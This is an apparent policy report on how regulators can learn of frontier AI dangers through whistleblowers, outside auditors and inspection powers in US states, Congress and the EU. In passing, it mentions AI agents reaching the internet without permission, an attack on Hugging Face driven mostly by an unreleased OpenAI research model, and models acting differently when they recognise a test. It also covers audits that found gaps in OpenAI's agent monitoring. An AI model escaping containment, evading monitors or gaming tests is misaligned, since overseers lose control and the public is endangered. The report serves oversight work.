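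An anonymous survey designed by AIWI and Coventry University could give a better idea of whether employees speak up. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about whether they know their reporting channels, what would stop them from using those channels, and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers, but it will have to be careful with any percentages, because employees with a grievance may be more likely to take part and the most frightened may stay away. AIWI also has an interest in the results because it campaigns for stronger protections, although the university's ethics board approved the questions.

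Better company policies can't fix the low confidence in government that AIWI found in its earlier survey. Employees take a large personal risk by reporting, and they have little reason to take it if they expect the regulator to ignore them.

AI companies have published little about their own whistleblowing systems. *Call on AI Companies* reported that five of six companies had not published a whistleblowing policy when AIWI began its campaign in mid-2025. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish one. Transformer criticized OpenAI's policy for giving few details of the protection it offers and for sending reports to the company's own legal team. In December 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish a policy.

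AIWI also wants companies to publish how many concerns employees raise and what happens to those concerns. These figures would be more useful than the policies, because a company can have a well-written policy that nobody uses. They would still need careful interpretation, because a company with no reports might have few problems or a frightened staff, and a rise in reports might mean that employees had begun to trust the system. At least one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, according to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, who did not name the company.

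### What happens in other industries

Research on other industries gives a better idea of who reports and what they lose by doing so. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly selected 30 cases from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they recorded dozens of facts, including the whistleblower's motives, whom they told and what happened to them.

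At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, a range that allows for cases with missing information. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half.

Half of them first told someone inside their organization, but by their last report, more than 80% were going outside. Transformer's writer, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, similarly found that almost all of them had tried an official internal channel before approaching the press. A company that handles internal reports badly may therefore delay a regulator's learning of a danger, but it also gives its employees a reason to go outside.

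Employee reports may come too late for regulators to act before an AI developer causes harm. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That can be soon enough for a fraud that lasts several years, but at OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the first warning signs in May 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face.

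The sample has serious limits, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. All 30 people made their reports known, so the study can't show how many others stayed silent or reported without effect. Famous cases are also less likely to involve anonymous whistleblowers, who made up only 13% of the sample. The retaliation figures may be too high for whistleblowers in general, since a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous.

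*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. When someone other than management exposed the fraud, it was an employee about 17% of the time and the SEC about 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

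In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator when unemployment benefits rose, which made losing a job less costly. They compared US states that raised benefits at different times. This is stronger evidence than famous cases because it covers ordinary complaints and the complainants did not choose the change in benefits. It also concerns safety rather than fraud, though a missing guardrail is much easier to recognize than a dangerous AI model.

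### What an AI employee has to weigh

Unemployment benefits would make little difference to most AI researchers, who have far more to lose in company shares. Employees usually earn these shares over several years and forfeit any they have not yet earned, called unvested shares, if they leave or are fired. OpenAI's policy reversal in 2024 protected vested shares, but researchers can still lose unvested ones. They may therefore have a strong reason to wait before speaking up, especially when the company's value is growing quickly.

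AI researchers have an advantage over many whistleblowers in other industries, because someone with experience of training frontier models can probably find well-paid work after a dismissal. But only a few companies train frontier models, and their managers may not want to hire a person known for reporting an employer. Researchers from abroad who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the United States. Beri and Baker suggest offering international whistleblowers S visas, which the government gives to people who help with investigations.

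Promises of anonymity help less in a small team, where the content of a report may identify its author. The dismissed OpenAI researchers felt they had to deny a leak about the monitoring of new models, a subject relatively few people would have known in detail. An investigator can reduce this risk by asking for a broad set of records rather than the one document mentioned in a tip.

Many people join AI companies because they want the technology to go well, and this motive can lead them to speak up or to stay quiet. It may make a danger feel too important to ignore. But an employee who thinks their company is more careful than its rivals may worry that a public scandal would only help those rivals. They may also think they can do more good by staying and arguing for better precautions, which is sometimes true.

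Uncertainty about the danger may be the most common reason employees stay silent. In fraud cases the employee often knows that the accounts are false, but an AI safety researcher may see a strange test result and not know whether it comes from a dangerous ability, a badly designed test or chance. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Few AI employees may reach that understanding before something goes wrong. Beri and Baker recommend that a whistleblower office advise people who aren't sure whether they have reasonable cause, so that they could get help before making a formal accusation.

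### Would paying for tips help?

Beri and Baker propose that the government pay AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their information. The SEC already pays 10% to 30%, and its program brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Grassley's bill would compensate employees who suffer retaliation but would not pay them for information.

There is some evidence that rewards encourage employees to speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared health care with other industries. Rewards are more widely available in health care because a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Other differences between the industries could explain some of this gap, but it is large,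 and it fits Beri and Baker's finding that money played some part in 27% of their cases even though rewards were rarely available.

Critics worry that rewards would attract weak or opportunistic tips. The SEC's experience shows that volume can be a problem. In the year to September 2024, the agency received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A state office with one or two AI experts could not investigate reports on that scale. Few people have inside knowledge of frontier AI, but anyone could report a suspicion about a chatbot.

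Paying only for tips that lead to a penalty removes most of the financial reason to send weak ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that stronger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. The office could also give priority to people who can show they worked on the model. An employee might still wait for a violation to grow so that the penalty and the reward would be larger. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI program would need a similar rule because its purpose is to learn of dangers early.

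A bigger difficulty is that penalties under SB 53 are too small to support large rewards. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000. The SEC's program pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and under the same rule a whistleblower would receive nothing for a single violation of SB 53. For a reward to match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, California would have to collect about $7 million to $20 million. A successful case under another law might produce that much, but an employee could not count on it.

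Rewards based on penalties also provide nothing to a person who reports a serious danger when no law has been broken. A state could instead pay a fixed sum for information that leads a developer to correct such a danger, or compensate the employee for shares lost through retaliation. Officials would then have to judge how serious the danger was without a court's finding, which would take more technical expertise than running a program that paid a percentage of fines. For reports of clear violations, a percentage of the fine with a guaranteed minimum would be simpler to run and could be large enough for an employee to consider the risk of reporting.

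## What can outside auditors find, and what do they miss?

An outside auditor can ask for records that an employee might risk their career by revealing. People use the word "audit" for three jobs. Model evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Compliance auditors check whether a company has followed its safety framework and the law. Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months and watch how it trains, monitors and uses its models.

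### What each job needs and can reveal

Model evaluators need access to the model, preferably before its release, in a version without safeguards and with its written reasoning visible. They could find that a developer has understated a dangerous ability, or that a safeguard the developer described as effective is easy to get around. They usually can't tell whether the developer skipped its own tests, because the model contains no record of those tests.

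Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, describes other weaknesses of this work in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Besides missing the dangers of internal use, evaluators who receive only the finished model cannot check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument. On June 26, 2026, about two weeks before the attack, METR published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a perfect test of that product would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

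Compliance auditors need access to documents more than to the model. They would compare the developer's safety framework with its test results, release decisions and incident records, and question the people who made the decisions. They are the outsiders most likely to find a skipped test, a waived safeguard or a false public statement. For instance, they could check OpenAI's internal record of the GPT-6 Astra release to see whether the company had assessed the model for loss of control. But a company that promised little and kept its promises would pass even if its models were dangerous.

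Embedded assessors need continuing access to internal tools, code, logs and staff. They might notice a danger that the company has overlooked, or that one team has seen but leaders haven't. If assessors had been working at OpenAI in May 2026, they might have heard about the agents reaching the internet without permission. But embedded assessors still depend on employees to tell them where to look.

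Outside auditors can find flaws within a few weeks. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe METR's three weeks at OpenAI, from July 21 to August 11. METR could read the company's code and internal documents, and it interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. It found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this. METR (2026) also found vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

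Rein and Kaufman gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page report. METR published an account on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. Such a delay is sensible while a company repairs its defenses, but a regulator who relied on the public version would not have learned of the problem until October 22.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first US state to make frontier developers hire auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from January 1, 2028 large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to publish a safety framework starts on the same date, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so the first audits may have only a short record to examine.

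The auditor must judge whether the developer is following its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are any material gaps, as MS Law Group explained before Pritzker signed the bill. Checking internal controls is the most ambitious part, because an auditor could report that nobody reads the monitoring logs even if the framework never promised that anyone would.

The developer must publish a summary of each audit and give regulators a redacted version of the report, according to the same analysis. The regulators are the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. They should learn more than the public does, but they may have to ask for the redacted passages to build a case. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins notes.

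The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's SB 315 as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which states verify what companies disclose. Cooley compares it to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. SB 315 still lets developers select their own auditors.

### What the White House accord promises

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which CBS News reported was voluntary but "morally binding". The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Transformer reported on December 4 that developers have until December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors.

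Because the pledge says "or", a company could arguably keep it by hiring an evaluator to test its models for biological risks, without ever letting anyone compare its conduct with its safety framework. A regulator would then be no more likely to hear about a skipped test or a waived safeguard. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. If a company never meant to keep its public pledge, a regulator might be able to treat the pledge as a deceptive business practice, but it would have to prove what the company intended.

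### METR at Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI

The two companies had promised more than the accord asked for. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

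In private negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

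These fears are reasonable. METR itself had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But another person told Reuters that the secrets a company considers most valuable can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, how a company trains a model may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model deceives people.

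Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, as Boero emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

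OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Between them, the four will study OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether they do what OpenAI intends). OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. Written rules on those conversations could help prevent disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR.

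Three of the arrangements differ in important ways:

| Arrangement | Access | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, with redactions that Anthropic requires; it may disclose that redactions took place and whether they mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying training, testing and internal use within agreed limits | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |
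| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests and records | Findings about released models only, with redactions of non-public information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation with an unusually broad scope. Apollo's team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. It will also examine whether training encourages this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

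*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest public terms for an outside audit. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation by its models. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which gives OpenAI a reason to grant them. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part.

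Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about it. This is a serious restriction because the public would learn nothing from Transluce about the kind of model that was mostly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the four assessors are good choices and their work is valuable, but that OpenAI seems to be retreating from its earlier pledge. He considers it plausible that the pilot fulfills the White House accord, as OpenAI says it does. The pilot could still lead to something stronger, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a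 broader assessment in early 2027.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

Two documents that METR published on November 5 show what auditors can do with deep access. They concern how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's AI research. Faster research could leave less time to notice and correct dangerous behavior, so Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this risk.

The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a significant speedup that had not yet reached a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's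 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement probably did not violate SB 53, since 1.97 is less than two and the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. But METR's discovery is the kind that a regulator would need to enforce the ban on misleading statements. An ordinary reader of the August report could not have known that the company was less certain in private.

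The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

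The review also came almost four months after the date of the models it covered. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator would often need the warning before the developer trained its next model.

For an earlier review, METR says Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, shared a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR published two versions of its review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the second (METR, 2026). An evaluator can therefore sometimes get a developer to correct its claims without involving a regulator, although regulators may then never learn how the original claims came about.

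### Must an auditor tell a regulator?

The Illinois law is the only US law in force or due to take effect under which a state receives audit reports on frontier developers. California requires large developers to describe how involved outsiders were in their risk assessments, but doesn't require those outsiders to report anything.

Under its voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but is not a public authority. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Amodei's pledge gave embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents but did not specify who should receive the reports.

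Whether an auditor may report to a regulator depends largely on its contract, because whistleblower law gives outside auditors little protection from the developer. If a developer refused to allow reports to public authorities, the auditor could make that refusal public before starting the audit.

Regulators can also request information from auditors, as the Federal Trade Commission reportedly planned to do with METR in its inquiry into AI companies. A legal demand for records would let an auditor cooperate without volunteering a client's secrets. But officials have to know that there is something to ask for, and their only clue may be a brief note about redactions in a public report.

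The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have required licensed assessors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the federal government. But company staff may tell assessors less if assessors must pass it on. Limiting the reporting duty to grave dangers and clear violations would let assessors discuss ordinary doubts in confidence.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Reports do a regulator little good if they are false. The best evidence on false reporting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose the next contract.

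Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Over two years they studied 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
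- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Many of them also worked for factories under the old system, where they continued to report less truthfully. The incentives seem to have mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

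The factories also reduced their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate readings.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not say how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little if factories had still paid the auditors.

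### Which of these conditions do AI auditors meet?

AI developers choose their own auditors instead of having them randomly assigned. Anthropic chose METR. OpenAI chose its four assessors and approves the individual staff that Transluce sends. Illinois requires each large developer to hire its own auditor.

The voluntary arrangements do more than the Illinois law to keep auditors financially independent of developers. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it easier to work without fees from developers. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Under the Illinois law, an auditor could come to rely on one developer's annual fee, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

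An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for future access. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose access to the developer's next model, and other developers may not invite it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that METR's need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, including an option to leave silently.

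*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR fails on independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

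In its review of the August report, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold, which weakens Gyges's claim that METR can't be a check at all. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR could tell the public that the threshold might have been crossed but couldn't order Anthropic to act.

A second team rarely repeats an outside auditor's checks. It would need the same records or the same version of the model, which usually only the developer can provide. The work of OpenAI's four assessors may overlap enough to expose an obvious mistake by one of them. Government evaluators could repeat a sample of the work more systematically if they had access.

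AI audits may differ most from Gujarat's pollution audits in what auditors measure. Technicians could repeat a pollution reading with an instrument, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries that people speak of "verifying" and "auditing" more confidently than the science allows, because companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards openly.

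Her objection applies more to judgments about danger than to checks on what a developer did. An auditor can check the records to see whether a developer ran a promised test before release, and a second auditor can use the same records to confirm the finding. A state could therefore copy much of the Gujarat system for compliance audits now, by charging large developers a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and having another team repeat part of each audit.

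### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model for deception or judge whether its monitoring works. Six METR staff are embedded at Anthropic, and six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI. METR is on both companies' lists. If developers insist that nobody may work inside two of them at once, fewer auditors will be available. Random assignment of auditors would also make little difference if only two or three organizations could do the work.

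Lowering the standard to meet a deadline could make matters worse, because a favorable report from an inexperienced auditor might persuade a regulator to look elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The shortage is less severe for compliance work. Security firms and large consultancies already examine records, interview staff and test internal controls in other industries. With help from a few AI specialists, they could check whether a company followed its written procedures. They would need those specialists to recognize a test designed to produce a reassuring result.

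In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to match the confidence of an audit to its depth. The levels range from a limited review over a short period to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. An auditor who had only a few weeks and partial access would have to report a low level, so that nobody mistook the result for proof of safety. The AI Evaluator Forum has a more modest standard, which covers the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its pilot at OpenAI.

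Illinois has until 2028 to decide what counts as a proper audit. Developers under the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to find auditors, and they can choose people who test models but don't check whether the company kept its promises.

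## What may a regulator demand or inspect on its own initiative?

A regulator with an inspection right can choose what to look at and when, whereas an auditor hired by a developer sees only what its contract or the law entitles it to see. The table lists six ways a government can get information from a company, from weakest to strongest, and who can use each one to check the safety of frontier AI today.

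| Power | What it can produce | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Whatever the company chooses to share | Any authority |
| Subpoena | Existing records, written answers and testimony, though a court may have to enforce it | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Order documents | Records and special reports, with a penalty for refusing | The EU AI Office, the FTC |
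| Test the model | New evidence about what the model does | The EU AI Office |
| Enter premises | What staff are doing and what the company's systems show | No US regulator of AI safety; the EU AI Office in limited cases |
| Station staff inside | A continuing view of the company's work | None |

### Requests that a company may refuse

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Both have skilled staff, but neither can force a company to hand over a model.

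A company may still find such a request hard to refuse. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before a release, would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June also gave developers good reason to cooperate. But the government could stop making these requests, and Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes.

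The US government used to demand more from AI developers. In October 2023, President Biden ordered them to report their safety tests of the largest models. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What a subpoena can get, and how a company can slow it

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General demand documents and other objects, send a company written questions, and make witnesses testify under oath. The office can issue a subpoena without a judge's permission or evidence that the company broke the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority over the subject, make its demand reasonably definite, and ask for relevant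 information.

The Attorney General could use these powers to demand a developer's test results, its release decisions and the messages in which staff discussed them, then question the people who wrote the messages. But a subpoena can obtain only what the company has recorded and what its staff remember. It can't require a developer to run a new test, so it won't reveal a danger the developer has never looked for.

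A company can lawfully slow the process in several ways. It can argue that the demand is too broad and spend weeks negotiating a narrower one. Its lawyers can withhold confidential legal advice, which may include an internal investigation they directed. They can also claim a privilege for trade secrets, although California law denies the privilege where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The company can then send documents in batches, beginning with the least revealing.

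If the company still refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a court to order it to comply. The court can hold the company in contempt only after it disobeys that order, and the company can appeal first. A company with good lawyers could take months to produce the records that matter, while it trains and releases new models.

California sued OpenAI seven weeks after serving the subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and complained in the suit that the answers it had received were thin. The suit gives the state stronger tools, because either side in a California civil case can demand to inspect and test the other's property and electronic data, and to enter its premises. OpenAI can object, and a judge would then decide. The first compulsory test of a frontier model in the United States could therefore come from a lawsuit filed after an attack.

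The FTC can issue similar demands when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to file special reports without suspecting a violation. It used this power in January 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and in September 2025 to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It could use the same power to ask all large developers how often their AI agents have escaped a test environment. But the FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, and has no general power to set safety standards for AI.

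### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the strongest powers any regulator now holds over general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 set them out in three steps.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The demand must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The AI Office may talk informally with the developer first. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to seek information the panel needs for its work.

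Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can demand access through the programming interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to test the model. An evaluator working for the AI Office could therefore check a developer's claim that its safeguards stop a model from helping with weapons, even if the developer does not want it checked.

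Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also require the developer to reduce that risk. It can restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may instead offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

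The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when those duties began. A developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

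No fine, compulsory evaluation or recall under these articles is publicly known. The Commission doesn't have to announce requests for information, so it may have sent some privately.

The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing of a model before it goes on the market, which probably puts a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack out of reach. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention visits to a developer's offices. A separate article gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, and those powers can include unannounced visits. But EU officials can't use them to enter an office in San Francisco without American cooperation. They have more influence over access to the European market, which a developer could lose by refusing to cooperate.

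### What California is considering

California may soon gain stronger powers. After the summer's hacks, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors and ordered officials to implement them faster. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

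Newsom also asked four outside experts to advise on further changes. The proposals in September included placing independent third parties inside frontier companies to verify their safety frameworks and assess their safety tests, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

California published its recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for mandatory outside oversight through every stage of training, development and deployment. This would be hard to carry out without continuing access to the company for auditors, but the governor's list of main recommendations doesn't specify that anyone would be stationed there. The legislature would have to decide whether auditors would be based at the company or only visit.

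Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further recommendations that would help regulators learn of dangers:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or skill.
- It would consider assigning auditors to developers itself.
- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report the critical ones.
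- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

State officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

If the state assigned auditors, it would adopt one of the reforms that produced more honest pollution audits in Gujarat. This reform seems needed. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them.

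None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7 and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators used a two-thirds vote to make it take effect immediately.

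### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who would examine a model and when.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The outline includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stricter rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

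Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would examine the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

| Proposal | Who would examine the developer | Status in early December 2026 | When it would start |
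|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | No bill yet | January 2028 for an ordinary bill passed in 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft | Emergency powers almost immediately after passage, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations, with approval needed before release | Introduced in the Senate | Only if Congress passes it |
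| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Revised version put forward in the House | Only if Congress passes it |

Each of these designs could have missed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of it, so a duty to get approval before release would not have applied. Verification organizations might have found the weak test environment, but only if the law let them examine research as well as finished products. Government evaluators stationed at OpenAI would have had the best chance of noticing the problem, unless they were testing only models OpenAI was about to deploy.

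The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models grow more capable and require a set level of human oversight. To enforce such limits, officials would need regular access to the company's research, and they would probably learn more from that than from any release test.

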